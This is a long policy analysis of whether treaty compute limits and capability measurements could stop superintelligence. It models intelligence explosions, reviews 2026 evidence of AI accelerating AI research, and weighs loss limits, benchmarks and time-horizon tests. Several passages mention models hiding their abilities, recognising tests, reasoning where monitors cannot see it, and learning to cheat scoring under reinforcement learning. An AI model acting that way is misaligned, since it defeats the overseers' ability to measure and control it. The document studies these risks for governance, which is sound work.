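The difference strongly affects how long a compute limit would last. Suppose that superintelligence would take 10^28 FLOP with the methods available when AI takes over the research, and that training efficiency grows at the same rate as A. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would then fail after a tenfold improvement, and a limit of 10^24 FLOP after a 10,000-fold improvement. The table shows how long each limit would last if the first doubling took a month.

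| Limit | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 4.9 months | 3.3 months | 2.1 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | 12 years | 13 months | 2.7 months |

The lower limit gains almost 12 years if r is 0.7, but about 18 days if r is 3. A wide safety margin is therefore a good defence against a fizzle but almost none against an explosion.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human effort behind it has grown. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates, as listed by Forethought, are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divided a median improvement of 28%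 a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees to get an r of 4. They advise treating this figure with great caution.

These estimates count efficiency gains but mostly miss new abilities and improvements made after pretraining. Eth and Davidson think each omission could double r, and their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. They then lower that range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments when they made the historical gains, and the question is what would happen if the number of chips stayed the same.

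The final range includes both fizzles and explosions, and the adjustments behind it are judgements rather than measurements. The number of researchers is also a crude measure of effort because it ignores how good they are. We therefore can't tell from these estimates which would happen, but they show that an explosion wouldn't require anything far outside the historical record.

The time it takes to train each new model also slows progress. Software can't double every five days if researchers have to wait three months for each training run. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten their runs. For example, a company with a 30-fold gain could cut its training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for a stronger model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

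### Whether research can do without more chips

AI researchers need both ideas and chips to run experiments. A million AI copies sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. The better extra thinking can replace experiments, the less this would slow their research.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, more thinking can keep making up for a shortage of experiments. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) find that with σ above 1, the condition for an explosion in the loop is the one given earlier, that λ is larger than β. With σ below 1, growth can explode only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI,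 which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

In the middle case, where σ is exactly 1, r times labour's share of the research process must exceed 1. In Greenblatt's model, that share is 0.55, so r would have to be above 1.8. An r of 1.4, as in image recognition, would produce a fizzle.

Ege Erdil, who studied these questions at Epoch AI, is one of the best-known sceptics of a software-only explosion. In earlier work, he and his colleagues thought the returns to research might be high enough for one, though the evidence was mixed. The sceptical case depends more on chips than on those returns. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that if experiments and insight are complements, better software can speed up progress only until compute runs short. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution,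 for AI research, so it looked at other parts of the economy. In American manufacturing, for instance, Oberfield and Raval put σ between labour and capital at around 0.7.

The next table shows, for different values of σ, how many times larger total research effort becomes when AI multiplies research labour but the compute for experiments stays the same. It assumes that labour and compute start out equally important.

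| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | No ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If AI research resembles manufacturing, even an infinite number of AI systems doing the research would be worth only five times today's effort, which would be a large speed-up but not an explosion.

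However, manufacturing may be a poor guide, and the equation gives odd results when applied to the past. The compute available for AI experiments has grown roughly 100-million-fold since 2012. With σ at 0.7, someone in 2012 who thought labour and compute equally important would have concluded that this growth could multiply research effort by at most five, which few people in the field would now accept.

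Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ directly from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Here σ is the percentage by which companies raise research compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of chips. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it for each employee. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which would mean that thinking replaces experiments very well.

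Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version that counted experiments close to the size of the largest models instead of FLOPs, because such experiments might be the useful unit. The largest models grew so fast that an experiment of this size became more expensive relative to wages, even though each FLOP became cheaper. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

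The two results therefore support opposite conclusions, and the data consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed. Their study is more useful for showing that the answer depends on the size of the experiments researchers need.

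Forethought gives some reasons to think small experiments are enough. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could also catch bugs before starting an experiment, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and compare it with everything others had found. Improvements to prompts and to the software around a model need hardly any training.

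### What a training limit would do to the loop

A limit on the size of each training run might make the shortage of experiments less severe. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, the important quantity is the number of experiments close to the size of the largest model, which is research compute divided by the compute of one large run. Large runs have kept growing until now. A treaty would hold them at a fixed size while companies could keep buying chips, so companies could run more of these experiments.

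At 40% of rated speed, a site with the capacity of Amazon's in New Carlisle could do 10^27 FLOP in about 42 days, or roughly nine runs of that size a year. It could do 10^25 FLOP in ten hours, or almost 900 runs a year. A run that small wouldn't spread efficiently over 700,000 chips, but the company could do many at once. A lower limit on training runs therefore lets researchers test more ideas at the largest size allowed, and waiting for each new model to train slows them down less.

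The limit would also slow the loop. Some of the best past innovations helped mainly in large runs, so researchers confined to smaller ones might run out of good ideas sooner. In the growth model, this is a higher β and a lower r. Developers also couldn't train a bigger research model, which is the easiest way to get a better one. Nobody knows whether these effects outweigh the larger number of experiments.

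Running AI researchers would be inference, which a training limit doesn't restrict. By Aguirre's estimates, 5,000 AI researchers working at human speed, about as many as the technical staff of the leading AI companies, would need the full capacity of 5,000 to 50,000 H100s. That is between 1% and 7% of the New Carlisle site's capacity, so most of its chips would be free for experiments. Models that reason at length need far more computing power, and the first AI able to do research unaided may well be such a model.

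The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, only compute limits the pace. If so, states could slow self-improvement by restricting the total compute that companies use for research. A limit on individual training runs would offer little reassurance, because it doesn't restrict that total.

### How much AI research AI did in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated how much of the company's research and development its model Claude was leading. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the estimate for August was 26%, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of it, and plans to give outside evaluators access to check such figures.

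Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true gain could be much larger because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, but it can't be calculated from the 26% figure.

The figures for code have the same weakness. In May, Anthropic said Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its products and tools, and by September the share was above 90%. *When AI builds itself* adds that engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. In a forum post, METR researcher Thomas Kwa considered what this implies for research. If engineers used to spend half their time programming and half deciding what to build, and every decision needs a fixed amount of code, then even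 free, instant programming could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise means engineers now write much more code for each decision, and some of it probably isn't worth much. One commenter described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the new bottleneck at the company. The article also reports a test in which Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This result may be more worrying than the amount of code Claude writes, because choosing what to try next is much of what a senior researcher does.

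The best evidence about the overall speed of AI development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, staffing and compute. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

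Most of the published evidence for a speed-up at Anthropic is one index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on the index have been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they were before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

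METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of it. The AI Futures Project bases its estimate of AI's contribution on that guess. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues note that this is about five months ahead of their "AI 2027" scenario. However, the figure comes from a single company and depends on METR's guess. Lifland and colleagues also published it within days and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

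Outsiders can't check that guess. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, because that evidence could help competitors. Salvaggio notes that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic was due to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion, and that METR has close ties to the industry. METR says it took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. The findings are also awkward for Anthropic because they suggest it had reached a danger threshold in its own safety policy. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

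*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a doubling in the pace of overall AI progress implies a much larger gain in researchers' labour. Part of that progress comes from adding chips, which AI hasn't sped up, so software must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra widens this range to two to three times because the size of the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Software progress depends about equally on labour and experiments, so labour must have risen by roughly the square of the software speed-up, or about four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings her rough estimate to tenfold.

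Anthropic's staff report a twelvefold gain from its internal models, close to Cotra's estimate. This supports the estimate only weakly, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

Estimates of how much extra labour would speed up AI progress differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall progress would double if researchers worked five times as fast. Anthropic had said that doubling it would take a gain about ten times as large as the one it had observed, or around fortyfold. The estimates differ because they assume different things about how much compute limits progress. If progress depends mostly on experiments, which need compute, even a huge amount of extra labour adds little.

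The 2026 evidence doesn't yet show which of these views is right. With ten times the labour, research effort rises 3.2-fold if σ is 1 and 2.4-fold if σ is 0.7, a difference too small for such rough measurements to detect. With a thousand times the labour, the increases would be 32-fold and 4.5-fold. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. That is evidence against a very low σ, but a σ of 0.7 would also allow some further acceleration before research effort neared its ceiling.

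### Controlling inference or lowering the limit

Scher and colleagues left the use of existing models unrestricted because AI could do so little in 2025. They conclude that states will also need controls on inference once AI can automate AI research.

That point was closer in December 2026 than when they wrote. If METR is roughly right, models that would stay legal under the agreement are already speeding up research considerably. The agreement's ban on research into better training methods would still apply to a company that used AI to do that research, but inspectors would have less evidence to work with. MIRI's plan for enforcing the ban relies on interviewing and tracking a few hundred key people, and AI copies can't resign, blow the whistle or be usefully interviewed.

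A general cap on inference would be a clumsy way to prevent automated AI research. Aguirre's cap would still allow 10,000 to 100,000 automated researchers working at human speed, if they didn't reason at length. That is at least twice the technical staff of the leading companies. A cap low enough to prevent automated research could also shut down ordinary services that use far more compute than the research would.

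States could instead restrict what inference is used for. Inspectors would have to distinguish AI that is improving a training method from AI that is improving a bank's software, and the two can look similar. The task is easier because the loop needs chips for experiments as well as for AI researchers, and only a few sites have enough for both. Sixteen H100s could run somewhere between one and 16 AI researchers at human speed, with no capacity left for experiments. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on AI developers and the largest data centres, and most other users could continue as before.

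Some research would still get past them. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues that states will find algorithmic research much harder to monitor than chips. He points out that any compute outside their control becomes more dangerous as methods improve, at least if its owner can get the latest ones. A method that AI finds at a large site might fit in an email, and someone with a hidden cluster could then use it without doing any research.

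The alternative is to leave inference alone and keep lowering the training limit. Someone who accepts Erdil's argument about chips, or Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate, would expect AI to speed up research only modestly. The growth model also allows for a fizzle, in which regulators would have years to respond if they had started with a wide margin. So far, the measured effect is a doubling of progress at one company, which a treaty could cope with. At a threefold yearly rate, a thousandfold efficiency gain takes 6.3 years. If software progress everywhere were 2.5 to 3 times as fast, it would take between 2.1 and 2.5 years, which is still long enough for a council that reviews its numbers every few months.

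This is a reasonable answer to the loop as it stood in late 2026. It is much weaker if r is well above 1 when AI takes over the research, because regulators would then have only weeks to act, and each cut in the limit would gain them only days. They also might not know whether r was that high. *When AI Builds AI*, a 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that the available evidence comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release.

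Anthropic's early-warning threshold shows how a warning could come too late. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The review came almost four months after the models, even though METR had unusually good access. Even a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have failed in less than three months if r were 3 and the first doubling took one month.

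Eth and Davidson suggest limiting the pace of software progress instead. Companies would commit not to exceed some multiple of the recent rate, such as five times, unless they had strong security, safeguards against misaligned AI and outside approval for major decisions. This rule would apply directly to the loop, whatever the value of r. But it would also allow faster progress than any METR measured at Anthropic, so a fixed compute limit could still quickly become ineffective even if every company obeyed the rule.

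## Telling during development whether a system is nearing superintelligence

An inspector who only counts the operations used in training can't tell when better methods have made a legal run dangerous. A treaty that forbids only superintelligence would therefore need some measure of the system itself, and developers already take several. Some are available before or during a run, when developers would lose relatively little by stopping, but the most informative measurements of a system's abilities come after the system exists.

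### Pretraining loss as a limit

Before a large run, a developer can train a series of small models, fit a scaling law to their losses and use it to predict the large model's loss. A regulator could ask for this prediction with the permit application and compare it with the loss observed during the run. If the loss fell faster than predicted, the developer would have made a mistake or used an undeclared method, and inspectors would have a reason to halt the run and find out which.

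A limit on loss would also avoid one weakness of a compute limit, which is that it loosens as pretraining improves. If a developer finds better data or a more efficient way to pretrain, the model still reaches the forbidden loss, just after fewer operations.

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. He meant these as voluntary commitments by companies, but states could put the same kind of limit in a treaty. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that he acknowledged: companies' figures are hard to compare, a given perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability, the measure leaves out progress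 made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

Loss depends on the test text and on how a model splits it into tokens, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have published. This problem looks solvable, because an independent body could test every model on the same secret text. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* used a similar method on 19 models that anyone can download, correcting for how each one splits text. The main result was much the same for web pages, computer code and a mixture of other texts.

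The missing link between loss and dangerous abilities is a harder problem. Larsen and colleagues aren't very worried about it, because they think AI development should slow down now, whatever the current loss means. That is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to slow all frontier development, but it doesn't help a regulator who wants to allow everything short of superintelligence and has to know which loss to forbid.

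### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered Pachocki in December. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. In his view, loss misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game a limit based on it, and such a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning.

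His best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. The table gives the figures from Kaplan's article that Faisal (2026) cites in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The scores are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
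| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rule against losses below 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a rough lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. An alarm based on loss could also have missed most of the progress of recent years. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 126 and GPT-5.2 at 153.

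Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a loss limit. Among the 19 models, capability at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% as fast as the best downloadable models improved overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), so a loss limit would roughly halve the pace of progress. At 6.9 points a year, developers could gain the roughly 12.5 points that separate GPT-5 from Claude Fable 5 in 1.8 years without improving pretraining. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies. They would probably put far more effort into post-training if it were the only legal way to improve their models, so the limit may slow progress by less than half.

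When reasoning models were new, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) made a similar criticism of laws based on the scale of pretraining. Lorica notes that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own. It rewards a model for results, so it can teach the model to cheat wherever the scoring allows. Given Kaplan's point about incentives, a limit on pretraining could therefore lead companies to build models that are just as capable but less trustworthy.

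The gaming is easy to see from the definition of loss:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln(p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and n is the number of tokens. If p is zero even once, the loss is infinite. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable.

An auditor would notice that, but a developer could be subtler. For example, it could make the model always give 5% of its probability to a meaningless token. Every other probability would fall to 95% of its former value, so the loss would rise by −ln(0.95), or about 0.05. The model would be just as capable, since the software that runs it can ignore the extra token. But at the recent pace of OpenAI's models, a difference of 0.05 amounts to about four months of progress. Companies usually want their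 models to score well on tests, but under a limit they would want them to look worse than they are, and regulators would have to design every test with that in mind.

Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch the worst cases by reading the training code and data, and by training the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. It would be less clear what to do about a company that had an honest reason for, say, training its model to predict several tokens at once. They also think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a loss limit set at today's level would come too late.

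They support the proposal anyway, because slower pretraining would gain time and the rules could be improved. They would also like it to restrict better pretraining methods, since companies would otherwise keep finding improvements they weren't allowed to use, and any company that left the agreement could apply them all at once. Loss seems worth recording in a permit system, but it seems a poor test of whether a system is superintelligent.

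### Testing unfinished models

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. A treaty could require developers to pause training at set points and let inspectors test the latest checkpoint.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testing a model usually takes at least one to two weeks, because staff run it about 1,000 times, six times on each task, then look for cheating and correct the scores. A site as large as Amazon's in New Carlisle could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about three weeks. The results of a test begun halfway through might therefore arrive after the run had ended, so the developer would have to stop training and wait for them.

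Tests on a pretraining checkpoint also underestimate the finished model's abilities, because the checkpoint hasn't yet learned to use tools or work through a long task. Inspectors could briefly post-train it before each test. But better post-training can add a lot to nearly the same base model, as o1 and o3 show, and the developer may know of better methods than the inspectors do. Tests would be most useful during reinforcement learning, but by then the developer has already paid for pretraining and has a strong incentive to finish.

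### How quickly benchmarks wear out

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best score they reported on the full set was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. That model used tools, which account for some of the difference, but the best models now mostly pass a test that almost every model once failed. The test's makers later issued a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% in October.

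A test distinguishes models well when they get about half the questions right, and poorly when they get nearly all of them right. On 1,000 questions, a score of 98% has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, so a regulator could barely tell a model that scores 98% from one that scores 99%, although the second makes half as many mistakes. Even a perfect score would show only that a model could match the people who wrote the questions. Fable 5.2 isn't a superintelligence, although it is already superhuman by this test, since probably no individual could answer three-quarters of the questions.

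The Epoch Capabilities Index is more durable because it can take in new benchmarks as old ones fill up. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that it uses item response theory, which puts models and tests on the same scale. In its usual form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the test and a sets how sharply the chance rises. A model doesn't have to take every test to get a score. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

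The index is fairly precise, too. Claude Fable 5 has a score of 162.5, with a 90% confidence interval of 159.3 to 165.8. If a treaty banned models above 165, there would be about a 10% chance that a model with Fable 5's results was really above the limit. To reduce that chance to 1%, regulators would have to stop developers at a measured score of about 160.4, only four months of progress below 165.

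It is hard to choose a threshold such as 165 because Epoch AI fixes its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so no score on it means "human-level" or "superintelligent". A model can also score high and still do mediocre work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

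### Time horizons

METR's time horizons use a unit that anyone can understand. METR pays skilled professionals to do a range of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of two hours means that the model should succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. It doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours, and models usually finish much faster than people do.

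The 50% figure can make a model look weaker than it is. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizons in September were 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%. On this curve, a model with those horizons would still succeed about 20% of the time at tasks of 123 hours, or about three working weeks. Someone who could recognise a correct result and run 20 independent attempts would get at least one correct result almost 99% of the time.

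METR's measurements have become much less certain as models have improved. Even after METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, few were too hard for the latest models. A few weeks later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, so that interval covers 13 months of progress. In May METR began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

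In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. In January, Cotra had given only a 20% chance to anything above about 40 hours by the end of the year. A working week is more than three times the 12 hours reported for Astra in September, though much of that gap presumably comes from the new tasks. A treaty that set its threshold in hours would therefore have to specify the tasks as well.

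Increasing an AI system's time horizon by the same multiple doesn't always require the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A regulator who assumed that each doubling of the time horizon reflected the same gain in ability would sometimes badly misjudge how close a system was to a threshold.

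METR can add longer tasks, but people must first complete them to establish how long they take. At the present pace, models' time horizons would grow from a working week to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months. Timing ten year-long tasks with three people each would take 30 person-years, and more capable models would exist by the time the results arrived.

### Tests of research and judgement

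Automated AI research is the most likely route to superintelligence, so regulators could test directly for the ability to do it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Running time has no maximum score, so a regulator could use this kind of test to distinguish better models for longer than an exam could. But the pilot covered only one small, well-defined task, and speeding up a script is very different from deciding what to research.

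The November update also included tasks that depend on judgement, and models did poorly at them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are some of the better evidence that current systems aren't close to superintelligence, and they suggest tests of judgement could provide useful warning for a while.

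### When the system is better than its graders

Tests of judgement work only as long as the graders have better judgement than the system. If METR's staff reject an AI's plan today, the plan is almost certainly bad. A superintelligence's plan that they rejected might be bad, or it might be good for reasons they couldn't follow, and it would get the same marks either way. Other AI systems could help with the grading, but they would need the judgement that current models lack, and the regulator would have to trust them.

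METR's time horizons also lack a human baseline for tasks that no person has done. No one has proved the Unique Games Conjecture, for instance, so METR could include it in a time horizon only by guessing how long a proof would take a person.

Some abilities can be tested even when they exceed those of any human. Proof-checking software confirms each step of a mathematical proof, so people can accept a proof they don't understand, provided they have checked that the formal statement means what they think it does. Chess programs can play each other, which is how we know that the best are far better than any human. People can also easily check how fast a program runs or whether a system has broken into a test network. Nobody has a comparable test for military strategy, diplomacy or persuasion, and a system that could overthrow a government would need some of those skills.

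Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that can be scored quickly and reliably, which are also the tasks regulators can measure most easily. Models will therefore tend to become superhuman at these tasks first. An alarm based on mathematical ability would already have gone off in 2026, though no superintelligence appeared to be near. An alarm based on strategic ability, which is harder to score, might go off too late or never.

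A test also measures only what the testers manage to get a model to do. Astra, for example, scored very differently on ARC-AGI-3 with different software. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that they can answer longer and longer questions without writing down any reasoning, which makes their reasoning harder to monitor. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

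### One alarm or several thresholds

A single alarm, such as "this system can replace the best AI researchers", is easy to explain, but it has to work the first time. Regulators could instead set a series of thresholds on a continuous measure, with stricter duties at each one. Steps of 5 points on Epoch AI's index would be about four months apart at the recent pace, or two months if the pace doubled. Regulators could examine what had changed at each step before allowing the next, so they wouldn't have to predict which score was dangerous. A series of thresholds is therefore better if AI improves fairly smoothly. In a fast intelligence explosion, developers could pass several thresholds before anyone had finished a test.

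Using several different tests is safer than using one, but the benefit is smaller than it would be if the tests failed independently. If three independent tests each detected 70% of dangerous systems, all three would miss only 2.7% of them. In practice, one cause, such as a model that hides its abilities, could make all the tests fail together. More tests also produce more false alarms. If each test wrongly flagged 10% of harmless systems and the errors were independent, 27% of harmless systems would be flagged by at least one test.

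A false alarm delays or forbids a useful model and costs its developer money. If a rival state ignores its own alarms, the country that stopped also falls behind. A missed alarm could mean a system that nobody can control. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed one and p the probability that the system is dangerous. Stopping is then the better choice when

p > F / (F + M).

If M is 100 times F, regulators should stop a run whenever the danger is above about 1%.

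That rule would cause many false alarms. Suppose 1 in 100 runs is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous runs and 5% of harmless ones. Only about 15% of its alarms would be real. Stopping would still be right every time, since 15% is far above 1%, but officials would see five or six false alarms for each real one, and governments might start to ignore them. The first response should therefore be minor, such as a pause of a few weeks for further tests.

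### What a treaty could use now

Kaplan would replace a single limit on loss with three measures: a capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check these measures. Together they are better than loss alone, but each requires a model that is already capable.

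The table suggests which duties the main measures could support in a treaty today.

| Measure | When regulators would have it | Duty it could trigger | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss | Before training | Apply for a permit | Leaves out post-training |
| Observed loss | During pretraining | Pause if it falls faster than predicted | Developers can disguise it |
| Capability index | During and after post-training | Admit outside testers | No score marks superintelligence |
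| Time horizon | One to two weeks after a test begins | Report the result, test more often | Unreliable for the longest tasks |
| Speed-up of AI research | After staff start using the model | Restrict its use in research | Evidence is confidential and hard to interpret |

The last measure tracks the danger most closely but is the hardest to put in a treaty. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR said that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. China would hardly accept such a finding about an American company when it couldn't see most of the evidence, and the United States would feel the same about a Chinese one.

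So present measures could trigger a duty to report, pause or let inspectors in. They could not support a duty to stop on the grounds that superintelligence is near, because no one knows what result would show that. States could still agree that developers must stop at a fixed threshold, such as a loss of 0.70 on a shared secret text, and inspectors could check compliance. But the threshold would be a precaution and, like a low compute limit, would forbid an unknown amount of AI development short of superintelligence.

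## Whether the limit could be in force in time

Even a well-chosen limit must take effect before anyone builds a superintelligence, and it could be too late in three ways. States might still be negotiating when someone builds one. They might have a limit in force, but one so far above existing training runs that it stops nobody until the danger has arrived. Or they might adopt a low enough limit only after inspectors can no longer find all the chips and models it covers.

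### How long agreements take

The United States and the Soviet Union opened the talks that led to START in June 1982. They signed the treaty nine years later, in July 1991, and it took effect only in December 1994, partly because the Soviet Union broke up after the signing. Those talks involved just two governments, bargaining over missiles that satellites could count.

Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, have gone on for 13 years under a UN convention whose 128 member states must all agree. Halfway through the November 2026 conference, 98 states supported a binding treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that Russia still objected in the last session, which ended on 21 November.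 The states settled for drafting rules that may have no legal force. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), so 15 years of diplomacy may produce no binding rules.

A limit that needed only American and Chinese consent to take effect would avoid a veto by 126 other states. But the US government is currently opposed. At the UN in September, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, while 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*).

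Supporters of a narrow ban can reply that governments would agree to it sooner than to a broad one. The best precedent is probably the nuclear test ban of 1963. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a complete ban since 1958 but were stuck on inspections. After the Cuban missile crisis they left out underground tests and agreed to ban the rest in less than two weeks of talks in Moscow.

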